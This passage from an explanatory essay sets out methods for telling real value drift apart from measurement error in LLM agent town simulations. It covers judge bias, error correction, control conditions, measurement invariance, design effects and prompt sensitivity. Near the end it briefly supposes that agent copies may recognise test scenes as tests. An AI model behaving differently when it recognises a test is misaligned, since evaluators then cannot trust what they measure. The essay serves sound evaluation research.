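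The size of the rates is less certain. Counting only the claims on which both judges agreed lowered the rates to 7.9% and 2.3%, although the first was still more than three times the second. The blinding may also have been imperfect, because a judge could tell from a marked quotation that the teammate had spoken.

### Checking judges in the sixty-model study

Parikh compared how 60 models from 13 companies responded to pressure from a user. Anthropic's models were especially likely to acknowledge the user's feelings, while Google's were especially likely to cite their own rules or the fact that they are AI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each supplied two of the six judges, so the judges could have exaggerated their own companies' traits.

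The differences Parikh found between companies' models don't depend on any one company's judges. Parikh removed each company's judges in turn and repeated the analysis. With all six judges, the company behind a model explained 59% of the variation in how often models acknowledged feelings, compared with 57% without Anthropic's judges. For how often models cited themselves, the figure fell from 52% to 47% without Google's judges.

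This test can't detect a bias that all the judges share. Parikh therefore also searched the conversations for typical phrases, without using a model. The results correlated at 0.71 with the judges' codes for acknowledging feelings and at 0.75 with their codes for models citing themselves. Such searches work only for codes with recognisable wording. Ada can treat people fairly without using any particular phrase, but a researcher could check the judges' codes for fairness against the prices she charges or the number of sacks she gives away.

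On fifty conversations, the six judges also agreed with one another more than three people did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.66 versus 0.46). The judges may have applied the codebook more carefully or made the same mistakes. Parikh reviewed the disagreements and added 113 codes to the human record, which then agreed closely with the judges' majority. But at least three judges had already proposed 112 of those codes, so this agreement is partly circular.

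### How a judge can create drift

Suppose a judge codes whether shopkeepers in Ada's town hoard goods when a neighbour asks for them. The judge detects 90% of real cases on both dates. On day 1, it also wrongly reports hoarding in 5% of the other episodes. By day 15, everyone is talking about a shortage, and the judge mistakes more of the prudent refusals for hoarding, so its false alarms rise to 15%. The rate it reports is

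**observed rate = true rate × detection + (1 − true rate) × false alarms.**

| | True rate, day 1 → 15 | False alarms, day 1 → 15 | Observed rate, day 1 → 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 20% → 20% | 5% → 15% | 22% → 30% |
| Drift towards sharing | 30% → 20% | 5% → 15% | 30.5% → 30% |

In the first case, hoarding seems to rise by eight percentage points although it hasn't changed. In the second, a real fall of ten points is almost hidden. A panel of judges wouldn't correct these errors if they all misread the shortage in the same way.

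If the researcher knows the judge's error rates, rearranging the equation recovers the true rate:

**true rate = (observed rate − false alarms) / (detection − false alarms).**

In the first case, this gives (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 20% for day 1 and (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 20% for day 15. The researcher has to measure the error rates separately for each date. Using the day 1 error rates for both dates would put the day 15 rate at 29%, so the correction would make the false drift slightly larger than in the raw codes.

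### How many human codes are enough?

To estimate the error rates, people need to code a random sample of episodes from each date without seeing the judge's answers. In a sample of 100, about 20 would contain real hoarding. Even with a very long log, the corrected change between the two dates would then have a standard error of about five percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a real change of eight points from no change.

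A simpler correction makes better use of the sample:

**corrected rate = judge's rate in the full log + (human rate − judge's rate in the sample).**

This is a basic form of prediction-powered inference, a method that Parikh cites but does not apply. It lowers the standard error to about 4.4 points with 100 human-coded episodes per date, and would lower it to 2.2 points with 400, which is small enough to detect a change of eight points.

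A small random sample contains too few cases of a rare code. If only 3% of entries contain deception, 100 random entries would include about three. The researcher could instead have people code more of the entries the judge flagged, plus some it didn't, and weight the results to match the full log. Im used a similar weighted sample, with extra attention to cases where the evaluators disagreed.

Both corrections treat the human codes as correct. Im and a second annotator had a kappa of only 0.31 on whether an agent had followed the company's policy, even after they discussed the criteria and judged the cases again. Correcting a judge against such codes would bring it closer to the annotators' interpretation, which may also be wrong.

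### What do judges add?

Besides being cheaper than human coders, language-model judges can recode the whole log quickly if a researcher changes the codebook. They are also easier to blind, because the software can give them each entry in a fresh prompt. A person who has read about a robbery on day 10 may remember it while coding an entry from day 9.

The judge's codes add less information than one might expect from their number. In the example without drift, human codes for 100 episodes per date would give a standard error of 5.7 points. Adding the judge's codes for the full log reduces it to 4.4, about as much as having people code 170 episodes per date. If the judge's false-alarm rate stayed at 5% on both dates, that equivalent would rise to about 270 episodes. Improving the judge's codebook is therefore likely to help more than adding another judge that makes the same mistakes.

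## What design would separate drift from measurement error?

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a flour shortage makes the 25 agents in Ada's town care less about fairness. The agents all use the same fixed version of one model, and each run lasts 29 days. Flour is plentiful on day 1, scarce from day 2 to day 15, and plentiful again from day 16. The researcher has to find out whether the agents' priorities changed and, if so, whether the shortage caused the change and whether the change lasted after the shortage ended.

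### Testing saved copies

The software saves each agent's complete state on the first morning, before anyone has spoken, and again on the evenings of days 8, 15, 22 and 29. Fixed dates stop the researcher from picking a moment when an agent happens to have changed. Ng and colleagues recorded their agents' identities on a schedule for the same reason. They also kept the last identity of every agent that died, without which a late average would describe only the survivors.

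The tests run on copies, as side queries, so they shouldn't affect the town. Each copy has to act in the same twelve short scenes, written in several parallel wordings. In one scene, a neighbour without bread asks Ada for flour when she has four sacks and expects a delivery the next day. Other scenes don't involve flour, such as two heirs disputing a will or a customer overpaying without noticing. Because the stock, prices and requests are identical on every date, emptier shelves or fewer customers can't explain a fall in the rate of fair choices. The scenes without flour test whether a change extends beyond the situation that produced it.

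The software can record most outcomes, such as whether a copy gave the flour away, sold it or refused. The researcher needs a codebook only for what the copies say, and has to finalize it before the first real run so that nobody can adjust a category after seeing which version shows drift. The coders don't see dates or conditions, and the researcher corrects the totals for known coding errors.

### A threshold fixed in advance

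The researcher also decides beforehand how large a change would matter, for example 10 percentage points in the rate of fair choices. After the runs, the researcher calculates a 95% confidence interval for the change that the shortage caused. If the whole interval lies between −10 and +10, the change is too small to matter. If the interval reaches beyond those limits and excludes zero, the result counts as drift. In all other cases, the result is inconclusive. Without this third category, a small study that detected no change could be mistaken for evidence of stable values.

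Degli Esposti used limits of half a point on a ten-point scale to check that a placebo message made no practical difference. The same study shows how hard it is to stick to a plan. One criterion fixed in advance was that the messages' effects on residents' trust in their council should follow a predicted order. A message meant to be weakly positive said only that the council was considering improvements to the water network, and it lowered trust by about half a point. With the original order, the rank correlation between prediction and result was 0.60 (p = 0.136), which missed the required significance threshold of 0.10. Degli Esposti then moved the message to its observed place in the order, added a rewritten version, and obtained a correlation of 1.00.

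The paper reports both results but counts the criterion as met. It would be safer to say that the original prediction failed. If a scene in Ada's town turned out ambiguous, the researcher should likewise report the planned analysis and test the corrected scene in new runs.

### What each control can show

| Control | What the researcher does | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet town | Runs the same 29 days with plenty of flour throughout | The shortage from the passage of time |
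| No persona | Reruns both towns with agents that have only a name and a job | A response to the shortage from a fading persona |
| Erased memories | Tests day 15 copies without some or all of their new memories | Change stored in memory from change in the model or software |
| Swapped memories | Exchanges the memories of two agents with different personas | The influence of memory from that of the persona |
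| Neutral retelling | Gives a day 1 copy a dry record of the shortage | The events from the way the agent described them |
| Return to plenty | Tests the agents again on day 29 | A lasting change from a reaction to scarcity |

The quiet town matters most, because agents can change even when nothing eventful happens to them. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave eight copies of a Qwen model private briefings about a budget and had them discuss it in pairs for 30 rounds. Each agent filled in an unrelated ten-item personality questionnaire before and after. The researchers added up the changes on five traits, regardless of direction. The total was about 1.65 points for agents that had talked and about 0.74 for agents that had the same briefings but hadn't talked, because answers varied from one attempt to the next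 even without discussion. Discussion therefore added about 0.9 points, or 0.18 per trait.

Another group wrote as much text as the talking agents, but in private. Private writing alone produced at least three-quarters of the extra movement, and the remaining difference was small enough to be chance. Without a quiet control, researchers studying Ada's town could attribute a change to the shortage when two weeks of ordinary activity would have produced it anyway.

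The table shows invented results for the rate of fair choices.

| | Day 1 | Day 15 | Day 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage | 70% | 48% | 52% |
| Quiet town | 70% | 64% | 63% |

The effect of the shortage is the change in the first town minus the change in the second:

**(48 − 70) − (64 − 70) = −16 percentage points.**

Two weeks after the flour returned, the effect is still −11. The wait has to be long enough for memories of the shortage to lose their advantage in retrieval. Under Smallville's rule, an unretrieved memory keeps 55% of its recency score after five days and 19% after fourteen. A change that lasts only a few days may just reflect recent memories in the prompt.

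The runs without personas help explain the fall. If agents without personas choose the fair option about half the time in both towns, Ada's drop from 70% towards that rate could mean the shortage weakened her persona's influence on the model. If their rate also falls by 16 points in the shortage, the shortage affects the model's choices whether or not it is playing someone who believes in fairness.

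Erasing all of an agent's new memories mainly tests the model and software. The weights never change during a run, so a day 15 copy restored to its original text should behave just like a day 1 copy. If it doesn't, the provider may have replaced the model, or the software may have kept some data from the run. Partial deletions reveal more about the agent. If removing only Ada's reflections restores her sharing, her conclusions about the shortage affect her sharing more than her records of it do.

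The researcher might swap Ada's memories with those of a miller whose persona puts profit first. Alisch and colleagues tested all four combinations of two personas and two sets of memories at a series of checkpoints. The checkpoints were related, so ten carried about as much information as seven independent ones. Ada's five saved copies likewise aren't independent pieces of evidence.

A researcher can also give Ada's history to another model. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) compares agents that inherit another model's history with agents that continue from their own. If both models made less fair choices when given Ada's memories of the shortage, the result would depend less on how one model reads those memories.

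The neutral retelling works as it does for the overworked agents. A day 1 copy of Ada might receive the record "Flour deliveries stopped on day 2. Ada refused nine of fifteen requests", and the researcher would compare its choices with those of a copy that had Ada's own memories.

### Real change, recalibration and redefinition

The researcher may also want to compare what the agents say about fairness on different dates. Suppose that each rating follows

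**rating = τ + λ × value + noise,**

where τ is the starting level and λ is how strongly the rating responds to the value. Survey researchers speak of measurement invariance when a question measures the same thing in the same way across groups or dates. Comparing average ratings requires τ and λ to be the same on both dates.

Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein (1984), in *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change*, quote definitions that Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager proposed in 1976:

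- **Alpha change** is a real change in level, with the scale and the concept constant. Ada gives fairness less weight.
- **Beta change** is a recalibration of the scale. After watching her neighbours hoard, Ada gives the same conduct a higher mark for fairness.
- **Gamma change** is a redefinition of the concept. For Ada, a fair price used to be one that each customer could afford, and now it is the same price for everyone.

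Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980), in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, propose a way to detect and correct recalibration. People rate both how things are and how they would like them to be, on both dates. The researcher then fits a line to each person's ideal ratings:

**ideal rating at the end = a + b × ideal rating at the start.**

If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the scale hasn't moved. If *a* is −1 instead, every rating is one point lower on the later scale. Ada's first rating of 8 would become 7, so if her rating fell to 6, only one of the two points would be real change.

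This method suits opinions about a workplace, but in a study of values the ideal itself may have drifted. If Ada now thinks fairness should matter less, the method could treat her change of mind as a recalibration and subtract it.

Saved copies allow better tests. To test for recalibration, a researcher can have copies from both dates read the same descriptions of shopkeepers and rate how much weight each one gives to fairness. If the day 15 copy's ratings are a point lower throughout, the scale has probably moved. To test for redefinition, the researcher can have both copies sort the same twenty deals into fair and unfair. If only the later Ada counts doubling the price in a shortage as fair, her rating for fairness could stay steady even though she now means something different by it. That redefinition may be the drift the researcher is looking for.

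Researchers can also ask people afterwards to rate how things were at the start, but that relies on memory. A researcher could instead show the day 15 copy the log of Ada's first day and ask it to rate the same conduct again.

In studies of people, the choice of method can change the conclusion. Schmitt and colleagues had 110 students rate their course early in the term and again just before or just after the first exam. Methods based on looking back and on statistical patterns in the answers gave fairly similar results, but one based on ideal ratings gave different ones. The study covered only one course and had no independent record of what had changed, so it couldn't show which method was right.

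The analogy with people fails when researchers estimate τ and λ, which normally requires real differences among many respondents. A hundred copies of Ada provide none, because their answers differ only through the model's random sampling of words. Agents with different personas do differ, but answering habits may distort those differences. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk tests to 56 models. A tendency to favour one end of the scale, or one labelled option, accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people.

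*GYROval* (2026) reports that people's average scores on ordinary and reversed items correlate at between −0.69 and −0.82, as expected, while language models' scores correlate at between +0.61 and +0.81. Models that agree with a statement also tend to agree with its opposite, so a stable statistical pattern in agents' answers may reflect a stable habit of agreeing. The same problem could affect the personality changes that Zheng and colleagues measured, although differences between models don't show how one model's answers change over time.

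Measures of human values don't always meet the standard either. *GYROval* notes that a well-known index of emancipative values lacks measurement invariance across countries, and that its creator, Christian Welzel, rejects the strict requirement. A researcher comparing Ada with her earlier self has less reason to relax it, because the earlier and later copies can both take every test.

### The town is the unit of replication

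The agents in a run influence one another, so one persuasive neighbour or an early theft could push all 25 in the same direction. Counting them as 25 independent results would be a mistake that *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls pseudoreplication. Its example is a million data packets from a single network simulation, which amount to "one experimental unit, observed a million times".

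The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in agents' results that lies between runs. The design effect measures how much information this costs. For *m* agents per run,

**design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.**

With 25 agents and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.3 = 8.2. Three runs contain 75 agents but provide only as much information as about nine independent agents (75 / 8.2). Adding more agents to each run barely helps, as with the panels of judges, because a run can never provide more information than 1/ρ independent agents, or 3.3 in this case.

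The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. Zheng and colleagues estimated correlations from −0.08 to 0.13 in towns of eight, with design effects of up to 1.9. With 25 agents, a correlation of 0.13 would give a design effect of 4.1, and three runs would provide about as much information as 18 independent agents. Three runs per condition would also be too few because six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so an exact two-sided test can't produce a p-value below 0.10.

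Suppose the change in an agent's rate of fair choices has a standard deviation of 25 points. The average change in a run then has a standard deviation of 25 × √(8.2/25), or about 14 points. The researcher needs about 32 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of 10 points, but would wrongly calculate that four were enough if they treated the agents as independent.

Studies on that scale are feasible. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a simulated technology forum 30 times, for 30 simulated days each. Detecting smaller effects takes far more runs. Atif and colleagues found that at most 6.4% of agents drifted. If that share of Ada's neighbours went from always choosing the fair option to never choosing it, the average would fall by 6.4 percentage points, and detecting this would take almost 80 runs per condition.

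The runs also need different starting populations. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) warns that results from shared populations and networks aren't independent replications. If every run began with the same 25 personas, the study would show only what a shortage does to those personas. The researcher could instead write eight populations and run each four times per condition.

### Would the result survive a different prompt?

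Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested how much a persona's layout affects behaviour. Two agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The persona, written either in plain prose or as a bulleted list, described a strategic player who wants to maximise the payoff. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. Most changes to how the agents saw their past rounds changed cooperation by less than 10 points.

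The wording of a scoring prompt can also distort the measurement. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2024), Ju, Williams and colleagues had older Llama models simulate a debate about economic policy. They then changed only the wording of the question used to score the agents' text. In the worst of four settings, the share of opinions on the wrong side rose from 11.8% to 44.0%.

If both towns use the same persona layout, the layout can't by itself explain why the shortage town changed more than the quiet one, but the shortage might have an effect only with that layout. The researcher could test this by using prose personas in half the runs of each condition and bulleted ones in the other half. With 16 runs each, the shortage's effects under the two layouts would have to differ by about 14 points or more to be distinguishable from chance. A smaller repeat on a second model would also be worthwhile,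 because in *Bias Cascade* (2026) the choice of model and the prompt's wording affected whether simulations reproduced known human effects, while population size didn't.

Some sensitivity to the prompt is tolerable. *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026) found that changes to the prompt altered the results of a simulated epidemic, but still judged the model robust. If the shortage reduced fair choices by 10 points with one prompt layout and 18 with the other, the researcher could still claim that it reduced them. If it reduced them by 16 points with one layout and increased them by 2 with the other, the researcher should report that the effect depends on the layout.

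### What the study costs and what it leaves open

The shortage town, the quiet town and their versions without personas each need 32 full runs, for a total of 128 runs and 92,800 simulated agent-days. The other controls use saved copies or the last two weeks of the same runs. Testing every agent on five dates, with four copies per scene, would add 768,000 short scenes. Testing eight agents per run instead of 25 would cut the number of scenes by two-thirds and keep about 85% of the information, because agents in the same run give similar results.

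Ye and colleagues accept that nobody can test every design choice, and argue that stronger claims need stronger checks. A researcher with a smaller budget could run only the two main towns and claim that the shortage changed the agents' choices, without claiming to know how.

Even the full study can't completely separate values from beliefs. A copy from day 15 may keep its flour because it doubts that the promised delivery will come. The scenes about the will and the overpayment reduce this problem, but a general loss of trust could affect those choices too. The copies may also recognise the scenes as tests, and those with longer histories may do so more often.

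The measurements also can't show what should count as a value. Suppose that two weeks after the shortage, Ada makes less fair choices in all twelve scenes, and that deleting three of her reflections restores her original behaviour. A sceptic who thinks Ada's fairness was only ever text in a prompt would say the same of its loss. Someone who counts her memories as part of her could reply that a person who forgot a famine might become more generous too. The definition of drift as a lasting change in priorities favours the reply, but doesn't specify how easily reversible a change can be and still count. Researchers who disagree about this can still agree on the findings if the study reports how widely the change extended, how long it lasted and which memories it depended on.
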